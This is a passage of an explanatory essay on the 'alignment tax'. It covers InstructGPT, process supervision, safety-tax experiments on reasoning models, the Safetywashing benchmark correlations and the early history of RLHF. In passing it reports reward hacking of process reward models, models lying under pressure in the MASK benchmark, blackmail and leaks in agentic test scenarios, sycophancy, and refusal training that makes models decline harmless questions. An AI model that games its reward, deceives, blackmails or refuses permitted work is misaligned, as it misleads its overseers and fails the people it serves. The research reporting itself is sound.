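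The contractors preferred the answers of the smallest InstructGPT model to those of the full GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many parameters. When both models had 175 billion parameters, the contractors chose InstructGPT's answer 85% of the time. According to figures in *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, tuning the largest model took less than 2% of the computing used to pretrain GPT-3, though this leaves out the cost of the contractors. These results gave anyone who wanted to sell a language model a reason to copy the method.

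The gains in safety were more mixed. On tasks that required a model to stick to a given text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. InstructGPT also wrote about 25% fewer toxic passages than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language. Without that request the advantage disappeared, and when the prompt asked for offensive language InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3. When asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, GPT-3 produced a list of unrelated questions, while InstructGPT offered practical tips. Ouyang and colleagues had put helpfulness first in their training data, and the resulting model was more obedient to all users, including those who meant harm.

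The training also lowered GPT-3's scores on several benchmarks, standard tests used to compare models. The table gives the largest model's results when each prompt included a few solved examples.

| Test | GPT-3 | After RLHF | After RLHF with the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (questions about a passage) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reading with some arithmetic) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
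| HellaSwag (common sense) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

The fix was to mix ordinary pretraining text into the reinforcement learning, with eight passages for every answer the model practised on. This doubled the training time but hardly changed the contractors' preferences. Strengthening the penalty for drifting away from the original model was simpler, but it did not repair the losses even at 100 times the usual strength. The added text helped less when the prompt contained no solved examples. The score on DROP then fell from 27.5 to 13.1, and the added text raised it only to 15.2.

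Ouyang and colleagues wanted to remove the alignment tax because it "incentivizes the use of models that are unaligned but more capable". They found that training a model to follow instructions made it far more useful to customers but weakened some of its other abilities, most of which they recovered by spending more on computing. People often draw a broader claim from the experiment than this result supports.

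### A tax on small models and a gain on large ones

A month after InstructGPT, Anthropic ran a similar experiment that added separate training in harmlessness. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) asked crowdworkers to hold two kinds of conversation with a model. In one, the workers asked for help with a task and picked the more helpful of two replies at each turn. In the other, they tried to provoke the model into helping with a crime or using toxic language, and picked the more harmful reply, so that a preference model could learn to score such replies low.

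The researchers then tested models of many sizes on seven benchmarks. The small models had "severe" alignment taxes, meaning that alignment training made them less capable. The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better after the training than before it without solved examples in the prompt, and equally well with them. Models that had already specialised in Python also got better at programming after training on ordinary conversations. Bai and colleagues' answer to whether alignment training harms capability was "an almost-categorical no", at least for large models.

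The gain disappeared when the prompt contained solved examples, so the training probably helped the models recognise what kind of answer was expected more than it taught them anything new. The raw pretrained model is also the weak baseline described earlier. Harmlessness training could well reduce performance relative to a model trained only to be helpful, because the two aims conflicted. Preference models trained only on helpfulness conversations or only on harmlessness conversations did much worse than chance at judging the other kind, because a refusal looks unhelpful and a helpful reply to someone planning a bank robbery is harmful. Models trained only for helpfulness were also far easier to provoke into harmful replies.

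A preference model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness conversations learned to handle both, and larger preference models did so better. This is encouraging for building models that are both helpful and harmless. But the benchmark gains come from the combined training, and they could be due entirely to the helpfulness training.

### Rewarding the steps

In 2023 OpenAI announced a result that seemed to be a clearer case of safety and capability improving together. Language models solve hard problems better when they write out their reasoning, which is called a chain of thought. A developer can reward a model for a correct final answer (outcome supervision) or for each correct step in its reasoning (process supervision). Outcome supervision sometimes rewards bad reasoning that reaches the right answer. Process supervision trains the model to reason in ways that people have approved,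 which is why alignment researchers took an interest in it.

In 2022, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues found that process supervision and outcome supervision gave similar final accuracy on grade-school mathematics, although process supervision reduced the share of right answers with wrong reasoning. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) compared the methods again at OpenAI, using a stronger model, much more human feedback and the harder problems in the MATH dataset.

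The researchers began with a version of GPT-4 that had been pretrained but not trained on human feedback. They fine-tuned one copy to write solutions with one step per line, and called it the generator. They then trained two reward models to judge its solutions.

To train the outcome reward model, the researchers sampled 100 solutions to each problem and used a program to check the final answers. The reward model learned to predict whether a solution's answer was correct from the whole text of the solution.

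The process reward model needed people. Human labellers read solutions line by line and marked each step as correct, incorrect or ambiguous, and the researchers used these labels up to the first mistake. They collected about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. To make the most of the labellers' time, they mainly chose solutions that had a wrong answer but that the current reward model found convincing. The reward model learned to estimate, after each step, the probability that the step was correct. Its score for a solution with $T$ steps is the probability that all of them are correct:

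$$\text{score} = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_T$$

If the reward model assigns each step of a ten-step solution a 99% chance of being correct, the solution scores about 0.90. If it assigns one of those steps only a 10% chance, the score drops to about 0.09.

For the test, the generator wrote up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems, and a program checked whether the solution each reward model rated highest had the right answer. The process reward model's top-rated solution was right for 78.2% of the problems. It beat the outcome reward model at every number of solutions per problem, and its lead grew as that number increased. The outcome reward model was only slightly better than taking the most common answer. On recent school and competition exams in mathematics, physics and chemistry, which the generator could not have seen in pretraining, the process reward model scored 72.9%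 and the outcome reward model 63.8%.

This comparison was not quite fair, because the two reward models had learned from different solutions. Lightman and colleagues ran a smaller experiment in which every reward model trained on the same solutions and only the labels differed. Human labels would have cost too much, so the large process reward model supplied them. Process labels again produced better reward models, at every training set size. Checking only the answer is a poor guide partly because it accepts lucky guesses. The large model could reject these when it judged whole solutions, and its judgments made better training labels than the automatic answer check did.

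In its 2023 announcement of the work, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, OpenAI wrote that process supervision "incurs a negative alignment tax, at least in the math domain", and that this could encourage developers to adopt it. OpenAI cautioned that nobody knew how far the result would extend beyond mathematics.

Critics pointed out that the experiment counted correct answers and did not test whether the method made a model safer, for instance more honest or better behaved when nobody was checking. The announcement said process supervision directly trains a model to reason in ways that people endorse, but Lightman and colleagues had deliberately trained only the judges and had not used them to train the generator. The experiment therefore measured a gain in capability, but the case for a gain in alignment depended on what might happen if somebody used the judges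 for training.

The comparison also left out costs. A program can check final answers at almost no cost, whereas process supervision needed 800,000 human judgements. If the alignment tax includes money and developers' time, as it usually does, process supervision could have had a positive tax even in mathematics.

### What became of process supervision

In 2024 AE Studio cited OpenAI's o1 as proof that a method with a negative alignment tax had reached the market. o1 was the first large reasoning model, a model trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers. But OpenAI had not publicly said how it trained o1, including whether it had used process supervision.

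A few months later the Chinese company DeepSeek matched o1's performance and published its method. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two models, R1-Zero and R1. To make R1-Zero, DeepSeek rewarded a pretrained model for correct final answers and for putting its reasoning between markers. DeepSeek did not otherwise constrain the reasoning, because it suspected that human ways of thinking might hold the model back. During this training, the share of problems that R1-Zero solved at the first attempt on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek then added more training stages to make R1, the model it released for general use.

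*DeepSeek-R1* lists process reward models among DeepSeek's failed attempts, for three reasons. First, individual steps in general reasoning are hard to define. Second, judging whether a step is correct is difficult, because automatic labels may be poor and human labels are too expensive to collect at scale. Third, the model being trained learns to get high scores from the reward model without reasoning better, which is called reward hacking. Retraining the reward model to stop this takes more computing and complicates the training. The paper adds that DeepSeek's failure does not prove the approach unworkable.

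This form of reward hacking could not have appeared in OpenAI's experiment, because the generator wrote its solutions without feedback from the reward model and so could not learn which solutions would get undeserved high scores. At DeepSeek's scale, with thousands of training steps, a model has many opportunities to learn this.

Process supervision also generalized less well than its supporters had hoped. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites a finding that existing process reward models typically did badly on mathematics problems harder than those in MATH and a similar dataset.

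Researchers are still working on process supervision. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), outcome rewards are easy to collect but uninformative, while process rewards are more informative but harder to collect, and easier to hack if the developer specifies them badly. Much recent work combines the two. *VeriGate* (2026) assumes that process supervision is useful and examines how to add it without losing the reliability of checking answers. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes a method that, on programming tasks, rewards good reasoning only if the finished program works.

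In *Save the Good Prefix*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) use the process reward model only to find the first mistake in a failed solution, which is easier to do accurately than scoring every step. If a model solves three steps correctly and goes wrong at the fourth, outcome supervision discourages all of its steps equally, but the new method gives some credit for the first three and discourages only what follows. In a sample of 3,000 failed solutions, 88% contained at least one correct step. Restarting from the correct part of a failed solution let a model solve 8 of 30 competition problems that it had failed in all 32 attempts. In training experiments on models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the method beat both outcome supervision and earlier uses of process reward models.

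These results again support part of OpenAI's 2023 claim, that process supervision can raise accuracy. The claim that it also improves alignment has less support, since Liu and colleagues, like Lightman's team, measured accuracy. Human approval was the main reason for thinking that process supervision made models safer, and many newer methods no longer involve people. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes one widely used method, Math-Shepherd, which judges a step by how often solutions that continue from it reach the right answer. This saves the cost of human labels, but it rewards steps that work whether or not a person would approve of them or understand them.

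Other researchers use software to check the reasoning itself. *LeanPRM* takes its labels from Lean, a language in which a computer can verify mathematical proofs. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that a learned judge of steps is as opaque and as easy to game as a learned judge of answers, and replaces it with fixed rules that a program can check. This approach still rewards sound reasoning, but it works only where someone can define a sound step precisely, and nobody has such rules for deciding whether an AI agent's plan is honest.

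### The price of refusal in reasoning models

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured the tax in a reasoning model, s1.1-32B, which has 32 billion parameters and which other researchers had made from an ordinary assistant. They fine-tuned it on one of two datasets, each pairing 1,000 harmful questions with safe replies. DirectRefusal has a short fixed thought before a plain refusal, while SafeChain has long reasoning before the reply. They then tested the model on 1,000 new harmful questions and on three reasoning benchmarks in mathematics and science.

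| Model | Average reasoning score | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary assistant | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training (s1.1-32B) | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |

About ten minutes of DirectRefusal training made the model almost perfectly safe by this measure, but left it worse at reasoning than the assistant it came from. SafeChain reduced its reasoning ability much less, but also improved its safety much less. Two other reasoning models with the same origin showed a similar pattern, except that SafeChain slightly raised LIMO-32B's rate of harmful answers while lowering its score on a science test from 49.5% to 41.4%.

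SafeChain's developers had reported that it improved reasoning on some tests. Huang and colleagues found losses on all three of theirs, and concluded that the tradeoff seems unavoidable when developers train for reasoning first and safety afterwards. Their experiment is too simple to settle that, because they did not mix reasoning problems into the safety training, as OpenAI had mixed in pretraining text to protect InstructGPT. DirectRefusal's replies are also shorter than SafeChain's, so some of the damage from DirectRefusal may come from teaching a reasoning model to think briefly rather than to refuse. SafeChain did the least harm to a model that had learned its reasoning from the same family of models that wrote the SafeChain replies. Huang's team suspects that safety training does less harm when its examples resemble what the model would write anyway.

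The table also shows that reasoning training had made the assistant more than three times as likely to give harmful answers. Reasoning training has this effect even when nothing in the training material is harmful. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) studies the effect in models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Its main set of 10,000 reasoning examples contains no harmful content. A keyword search flagged 146 of them, nearly all because a chemistry or science problem mentioned the poison ricin. Part of the tax on reasoning models therefore comes from repairing damage done by capability training. The SafeChain version of s1.1-32B is safer but weaker than the reasoning model, yet it is still better at reasoning and less safe than the original assistant.

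### SafeWork-R1

The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory reports the opposite result. It has proposed an "AI-45° Law", which *R²AI* (2025) explains as a rule that safety and capability should rise together, like a 45-degree line on a graph. Safety may lag behind capability or run ahead of it for a while, but a long lag makes catastrophe more likely, and running too far ahead may hold back innovation. *SafeWork-R1* (2025) presents a model built on this principle. The laboratory started with Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which handles images and text, and improved its scores by an average of 46.54% on safety tests and 13.45% on seven general tests.

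In long conversations designed to wear down a model's resistance, the share of harmless replies rose from 61% to 90%. But the judge was the laboratory's own safety model, which had also supplied rewards during training, so the model had been trained to score well with the same judge that later graded it. When staff read some of the conversations, they found harmful content that the judge had missed.

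The general gain cannot be credited to safety training. The laboratory first taught the model to reason at length, using examples that included the work of more capable models. It then used reinforcement learning to improve general capability, and added rewards for safety only in a later round that also trained general capability. It chose this order because models tended to forget their safety training when they went on to harder tasks, and because a more capable model seemed better at recognising danger. These observations are better evidence that capability helps safety than that safety helps capability.

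The gains were also uneven. The average score on five reasoning tests rose from 61.2% to 68.9%, but half of that increase came from a single test of olympiad problems. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, the score fell from 86.3% to 74.9%. *SafeWork-R1* describes this as "no significant drop", but a fall of 11.4 percentage points would probably matter to a customer who needed a report in an exact format.

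The project does show that one model can become much safer and also better at reasoning during the same training, and a developer could reasonably be content with that.

More recent work mostly tries to keep the losses small. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes several ways to do this, including taking safety examples from an existing reasoning model and leaving the parameters most important for reasoning unchanged during training. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, some earlier remedies reduced the tax but left a slight loss. *SAVeR²* (November 2026) aims to improve safety without reducing general capability by using rewards that a program can verify and concentrating on examples of moderate difficulty. Under its definition, a model whose reasoning stays the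 same or improves has no tax. These researchers would count a tax of zero as success, a more modest goal than OpenAI's in 2023.

### Why the results differ

Model size explains some of the disagreement. Both of Anthropic's early experiments, one with a prompt and one with human feedback, hurt small models and helped large ones. A large model may have enough capacity to learn new behaviour without losing abilities it already had.

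InstructGPT does not fit this pattern. Before the fix, RLHF lowered the score on SQuADv2 by about 11 points in the smallest model, 10 in the middle one and 18 in the largest. The largest model also lost the most on DROP and in translation. On HellaSwag without solved examples, OpenAI's largest model fell from 78.1% to 74.3%, while Anthropic's large models improved. Size cannot explain this difference, since OpenAI's model was more than three times as large as Anthropic's largest. But OpenAI first taught GPT-3 to imitate contractors' answers, a stage that Anthropic left out, and a version with only this imitation training already scored lower on HellaSwag and DROP than the original GPT-3. Some of InstructGPT's losses therefore probably came from imitation, which developers could avoid or improve, rather than from the attempt to align the model.

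Which safety property developers train matters more. Following instructions is close to what customers mean by capability, so training for it usually makes a model look more capable. A model can also get better at recognizing when it might be wrong as it becomes more accurate. The Shanghai laboratory trained its model to search the internet and state how confident it was, rewarding both accuracy and honest confidence. On four sets of research questions, the share of correct answers rose from 26% to 43%, and the share of confident wrong answers fell from 43% to 8%. Greater accuracy doesn't always bring fewer confident errors, however. In the same test, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was more accurate than the older GPT-4o but gave confident wrong answers 46% of the time, compared with 28% for GPT-4o.

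Refusal training is different because it teaches a model to decline requests it could fulfill. Even if the training does no other damage, the model is less useful to the people it refuses, and poorly designed training can make it refuse harmless questions too.

DeepSeek's R1-Zero model often mixed English and Chinese in one chain of thought, so the company gave R1 an extra reward for sticking to one language. The reward slightly lowered R1's performance, but DeepSeek kept it because people preferred reasoning they could read. This choice also helps anyone who wants to supervise a model by reading its reasoning, although DeepSeek made it for its users.

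The last source of disagreement is what counts as capability. R1-Zero and R1 came from the same pretrained model, but R1 was also trained on human-style examples and on people's preferences, including for harmless answers.

| Test | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (how often a judge prefers its answers) | 24.7 | 87.6 |
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 46.6 | 83.3 |
| AIME 2024 (American mathematics competition) | 77.9 | 79.8 |
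| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.8 | 71.5 |
| CNMO 2024 (Chinese mathematics competition) | 88.1 | 78.8 |

Figures from the same table show an enormous gain if capability is measured by what users like, but a mixed result with some losses if it is measured by performance on the hardest science and mathematics.

A company has good reason to judge its models by what users like. Only about 18% of the customer prompts that OpenAI collected for InstructGPT were classification tasks or questions with definite answers, while about 57% were open-ended writing or brainstorming. A model could therefore score lower on DROP and still be a better product for OpenAI. The same loss would matter more to a laboratory that wanted a model to solve research problems, and it might prefer a model closer to R1-Zero, with less readable reasoning and no harmlessness training.

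## Whether safety benchmarks measure anything beyond capability

Companies often cite higher scores on safety benchmarks as evidence of progress on safety. If a benchmark's scores rise whenever models become more capable, a company can train a larger model and present the result as a safety advance. A donor who pays researchers to raise the score may be paying for an improvement that the next model would have brought anyway. Experiments that retrain one model cannot show how many benchmarks have this problem. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) looked for the problem in *Safetywashing* by comparing dozens of models.

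### A single score for capability

The main analysis covered 26 chat models from families such as Llama, Qwen and Mistral, with half a billion to 180 billion parameters. Each model took twelve capability tests on subjects including mathematics, medicine, common sense and general knowledge.

Ren and colleagues rescaled the results so that every test had the same average and the same spread. They then combined the twelve results into one number with principal component analysis, a standard way of finding the main pattern in a table of data. The method gives each test a weight, chosen so that the combined scores differ as much as possible from model to model, and tests that rise and fall together tend to get the most weight. The capability score of model $i$ is

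$$c_i = \sum_j w_j z_{ij}$$

where $z_{ij}$ is its rescaled result on test $j$ and $w_j$ is the weight of that test. Scores ran from −7.6 for the smallest Qwen model to 4.9 for Mixtral 8x22B. This single number captured 70.8% of the variation in all twelve tests, because a model that did well on one usually did well on the others.

The researchers then ran the same models on safety benchmarks, reversing some scores so that a higher number always meant a safer model. For each benchmark, they calculated the rank correlation between the models' safety scores and their capability scores. A rank correlation is 1 if two lists put the models in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite, and near 0 if they are unrelated. They also calculated each benchmark's correlation with the computing power used in training, which they could estimate for 21 of the 26 models.

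### An example with five models

Suppose that five models take two safety benchmarks, and that rank 5 means the most capable or the safest.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Safety rank, benchmark A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Safety rank, benchmark B | 3 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

If $d$ is the difference between a model's two ranks and $n$ is the number of models, the rank correlation is

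$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

On benchmark A only the last two models change places, so the squared rank differences add up to 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. On benchmark B they add up to 4 + 9 + 4 + 4 + 1 = 22, and the correlation is 1 − 132/120 = −0.1.

If scores on A have a 0.9 correlation with capability, a funder should suspect that they will rise as models improve, regardless of who pays for safety research. Before giving a grant, she could ask for evidence that the proposed method raises a model's score without changing its capability. More capable models have not scored higher on B, so progress there probably requires dedicated safety research. She should still check that B measures something real, because random scores would also have a correlation near zero with capability.

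Five models are too few to establish either conclusion. If the safety ranks were in random order, a correlation of 0.9 or more would occur one time in 24. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) met the same problem in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, which compares safety benchmarks for AI agents. Among seven models, those better at recognising harmless behaviour seemed worse at avoiding harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64, but with 18 models the correlation was 0.02.

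### What rose and what fell

The table gives the main results for chat models in *Safetywashing*.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability | Correlation with computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| ETHICS | Recognising moral considerations | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| ANLI | Language questions chosen to fool older models | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 | 0.83 |
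| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| AdvGLUE | Language tasks with typos and rewording | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Chatbot Arena | Winning users' votes | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| GCG | Resisting computer-generated jailbreaks | −0.28 | −0.09 |
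| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting jailbreaks written by people | −0.31 | −0.15 |
| BBQ Ambiguous | Avoiding bias when information is missing | −0.37 | −0.18 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −0.50 | −0.32 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 | −0.91 |

Jailbreaks are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. The capability tests had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another, so the benchmarks at the top of the table are no more distinct from capability than two capability tests are from each other. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 0.40 as low, and concluded that about half of the safety benchmarks they examined largely tracked capability.

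The choice of scoring formula can create this problem. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. A model that always claims 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that always claims 60% and is right 60% of the time. But the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, is 0.09 for the first model and 0.24 for the second, and a lower score is better. Across the chat models, Brier results had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, compared with 0.20 for a formula that measures only calibration error.

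WMDP's strong negative correlation with capability comes mostly from its design. It asks for knowledge that could help someone build weapons and counts wrong answers as safe, so it is close to a capability test with the score reversed. A company could not use it to pass off a larger model as a safer one, but the result is weak evidence of how well the company keeps that knowledge from dangerous users.

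MACHIAVELLI's place in the table is doubtful. In the NeurIPS version of the study, Ren and colleagues used 22 chat models and reported correlations of 0.46 to 0.55, which would mean that more capable models seek power less. The figures in the two versions are almost the same size but have opposite signs, so the scoring was probably reversed by mistake in one of them. BBQ Ambiguous also changed sign, from −0.37 to 0.29. In both versions, more capable models were more sycophantic.

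### Working on what scale does not solve

*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a post about the study, tells researchers to "focus on safety problems that aren't solved with scale." The title refers to an essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton, who observed that methods able to use ever more computing power eventually overtake methods designed to make the most of a fixed amount. Companies will keep building more capable models, so problems that shrink as capability grows will shrink without help from safety researchers. The post also warns that safety research may get only a small share of computing power once AI systems do most AI research, and should not use it on goals that amount to making models smarter.

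This is a serious challenge to the instrumental justification, because the safety work that is easiest to defend as useful to developers may need outside money the least, like project A in the earlier funding example.

Ren and colleagues also recommend developing training methods that make a safety property improve with capability. Their example is RLHF, which made larger models less toxic, something pretraining and simpler fine-tuning had struggled to do. Supporters of the instrumental justification can welcome this recommendation, because once such a method exists, a developer that wants only a more capable model will also get a safer one. Safety researchers can then move on to a problem that greater capability does not yet solve.

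A low correlation between a safety benchmark and capability therefore helps a funder find neglected problems, but a successful method may raise that correlation. A researcher who judged every benchmark by how independent it is of capability could mistake this success for a failure.

### What the correlations leave open

A correlation between capability and safety scores across models does not show that a particular safety method adds nothing. People in richer countries tend to live longer, but vaccines save lives at any level of income. Likewise, more capable models may generally score higher on TruthfulQA, but a good training method can still raise the score of a model of fixed size.

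One reader of *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* objected that safety work could be producing some of the correlation that seems to come from capability, because more capable models usually come out later, when developers know more about safety. The reader added that the correlation for weapons knowledge could become positive if developers began removing dangerous knowledge from their best models, and that someone could change the result by choosing which models to include. One of the study's contributors agreed that the correlations are not causal and depend on the choice of models, but defended them as a practical starting point for judging which problems will persist.

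Post-training apparently weakened the link between capability and harmful answers in the study by Ren and colleagues. When they made plain harmful requests, more capable pretrained models were clearly less safe, with a correlation of −0.66 between capability and safety. Among chat models, the correlation was only −0.18, although the two groups did not contain exactly the same models.

The objection matters even more for scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot fully check. *Safetywashing* lists GPQA and QuALITY as oversight benchmarks because researchers use their questions in oversight experiments. These experiments test whether a weaker judge can get reliable answers out of a stronger system. A model's own score on the questions doesn't measure this, so the high correlations are weak evidence about whether oversight methods work. Ren and colleagues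 have a better case when researchers present higher accuracy on these questions as progress on oversight.

A property can also matter even if it improves with capability. Rank correlation depends only on the order of the models. If five models, from least to most capable, resisted 10%, 11%, 12%, 13% and 14% of attacks, the correlation would be perfect, but the best model would still fail 86% of the time. People also use today's models before better ones arrive. The NeurIPS version says that some properties may improve with capability without being fully solved, and recommends continued safety work in those cases.

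### Trends that change with size

On TruthfulQA, larger models did worse among early language models because they repeated more popular misconceptions, but larger models did better among later ones. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* predicts that the trend for sycophancy may reverse in the same way. If it does, a funder who relied on the 2024 figures would have spent money on a problem that was about to shrink.

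Later evidence on the prediction is inconclusive. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* cites an experiment on Qwen models that read images, in which sycophancy about the images rose from 72.4% in the 7-billion-parameter model to 95.3% in the 72-billion-parameter model. Another fault, relying on the question's wording instead of the image, fell from 27.5% to 4.7% in the same models.

The paper's own pilot measured how much computing it took to train Qwen2.5 models of increasing size to a fixed safety target. The amount needed to correct false answers hardly changed with size. The amount needed to correct risky attitudes the models expressed grew roughly as $N^{0.48}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters, so a model ten times larger needed about three times as much. For sycophancy the estimate was $N^{0.89}$, or nearly eight times as much, but it was too uncertain to show whether the amount grew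 more slowly than model size.

For false answers and risky attitudes, the required effort grew faster among larger models than among smaller ones. A trend that looks reassuring in small models may therefore become less reassuring in larger ones, even if the training method stays the same.

### Newer benchmarks and newer models

A single capability score still describes newer models fairly well. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* (2026), which covers 421 models, reports an average of 0.79. Comparing models built years apart inflates these correlations, because such models differ on almost every task. The 2026 paper notes that its results are consistent with either one underlying ability or several separate ones that improved over the same period.

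Some safety measures do not improve with capability. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) followed the earlier advice and tried to separate honesty from knowledge. It put models in situations that rewarded a false statement, such as writing a misleading press release, then asked neutral questions to find out what they would normally say was true. A model counted as lying only if its statement under pressure contradicted its neutral answers. Across 27 models, training compute had a correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty, so models trained with more compute tended to be more accurate but also to lie more readily.

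A reader of the Center for AI Safety's *AISN 49 Superintelligence Strategy* objected that more capable models may be better at playing whatever role a prompt implies. If so, some of the measured dishonesty could be obedience, although a false press release would still mislead its readers.

The closest thing to a replication is the audit by Wang and colleagues, who tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on agent-safety benchmarks. They measured capability with GPQA and MMLU, a test of general knowledge. In one benchmark, R-Judge, a model reads records of an agent's actions and decides whether they were unsafe. Its headline score correlated at 0.76 with MMLU, but the share of harmless records that models correctly recognised as harmless correlated at only 0.16. A program that always answered "unsafe" would also have got a higher headline score than five of the 21 models with valid results.

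More capable models in the audit tended to do better at customer-service tasks (correlation 0.60) but worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44). When Wang and colleagues expanded the blackmail and leaks comparison from 21 models to 40, the correlation weakened to −0.16, with a wide margin of error. These results suggest that capability does not reliably prevent such behaviour, but they are poor evidence that capability causes it. Models from different developers also differed considerably at similar levels of capability.

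Other comparisons also show an uneven relationship between capability and safety. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) notes several benchmarks on which more capable agents were easier to attack or misbehaved more on their own. In *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*, Concordia AI found that reasoning models were far more capable than others in 2025 but about equally safe. Late that year, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* ranked Google's Gemini 3 Pro first on capability but ninth on safety, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 ranked second on capability and first on safety. Highly capable models could therefore rank high or low on safety, which leaves plenty of room for developers' choices to affect the result.

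The most recent models show a similar gap on a narrower test. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) examines how 15 models apply human rights to people's actual circumstances, and scores their answers for capability and for avoiding harm. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol had the highest capability score by 0.54 points, but avoided harm barely better than Kimi K2.6, whose capability score was 1.06 points lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability, but 0.09 points worse on avoiding harm.

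## How human-feedback training and interpretability fed capability work

To judge whether a particular piece of safety research helped companies build stronger AI, people turn to history, because scores from dozens of models can show only whether safety and capability rise together. They often argue about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. Safety researchers did much of the early work on both, and AI developers later found uses for both. Papers and product releases can establish who did what and when, but not how fast AI would have advanced if those researchers had done something else. As a result, people who agree on nearly all the facts still disagree about whether the work did more good than harm.

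### Why safety researchers built RLHF

Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, traces the work to a view he had held since 2015. He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI system was to have people judge its actions by their likely consequences, and to train it to act in ways they rated highly. He also expected this to go wrong, because people often can't tell what an action will lead to, and because a system might behave well until it could do serious damage too quickly for anyone to stop it. But before 2017 most machine-learning researchers he talked to dismissed the approach because they thought human judgements were too expensive to train on, and they had little interest in what would go wrong once it became affordable. Christiano wanted a working version so that people would start on the deeper problems.

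Christiano joined OpenAI full time in 2017 and considered starting with simulated feedback, in which a program stands in for the human judge. His manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that real human feedback would be more convincing, and the first project went surprisingly well. Reinforcement learning was then mostly confined to games and simulations. Christiano wanted to apply the method to language, but a prototype that year did not look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving, later chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, joined in mid-2017 and hoped to move on from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge. In 2018 Irving started a larger team, which finished its first project on language models in 2019.

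That project needed a lot of new software for working with large language models, which the team built while OpenAI was developing GPT-2. When Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over, and the team refined the method until it seemed ready for products. Ryan Lowe led the effort to apply it there, which produced InstructGPT, a model whose answers contractors preferred to those of a far larger GPT-3. Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021, and the company released ChatGPT in November 2022.

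Christiano justified the work by its benefits to later safety research, not by its value to OpenAI's customers. He argued that it is hard to interest anyone in a speculative flaw in a method nobody has built, and that researchers can learn from a working system which predicted failures are real. Debate and similar proposals need the same machinery, since they also train a model on the judgements of an expensive overseer. And researchers who have turned one theory into a working system will be better at doing it again. He worried that a safety community that avoided any problem whose solution might make AI useful would never learn to do the engineering.

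Christiano concedes that one of these benefits arrived late. Most of the follow-up work failed with GPT-3 and seems to have started working only with later models. He had expected debate and related methods to give interesting results in models about a hundredth of the size they turned out to need. The best argument he knows against the value of the work is therefore that researchers could have waited for somebody else to develop RLHF and spent the intervening years on methods that worked in smaller models.

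### The argument over ChatGPT

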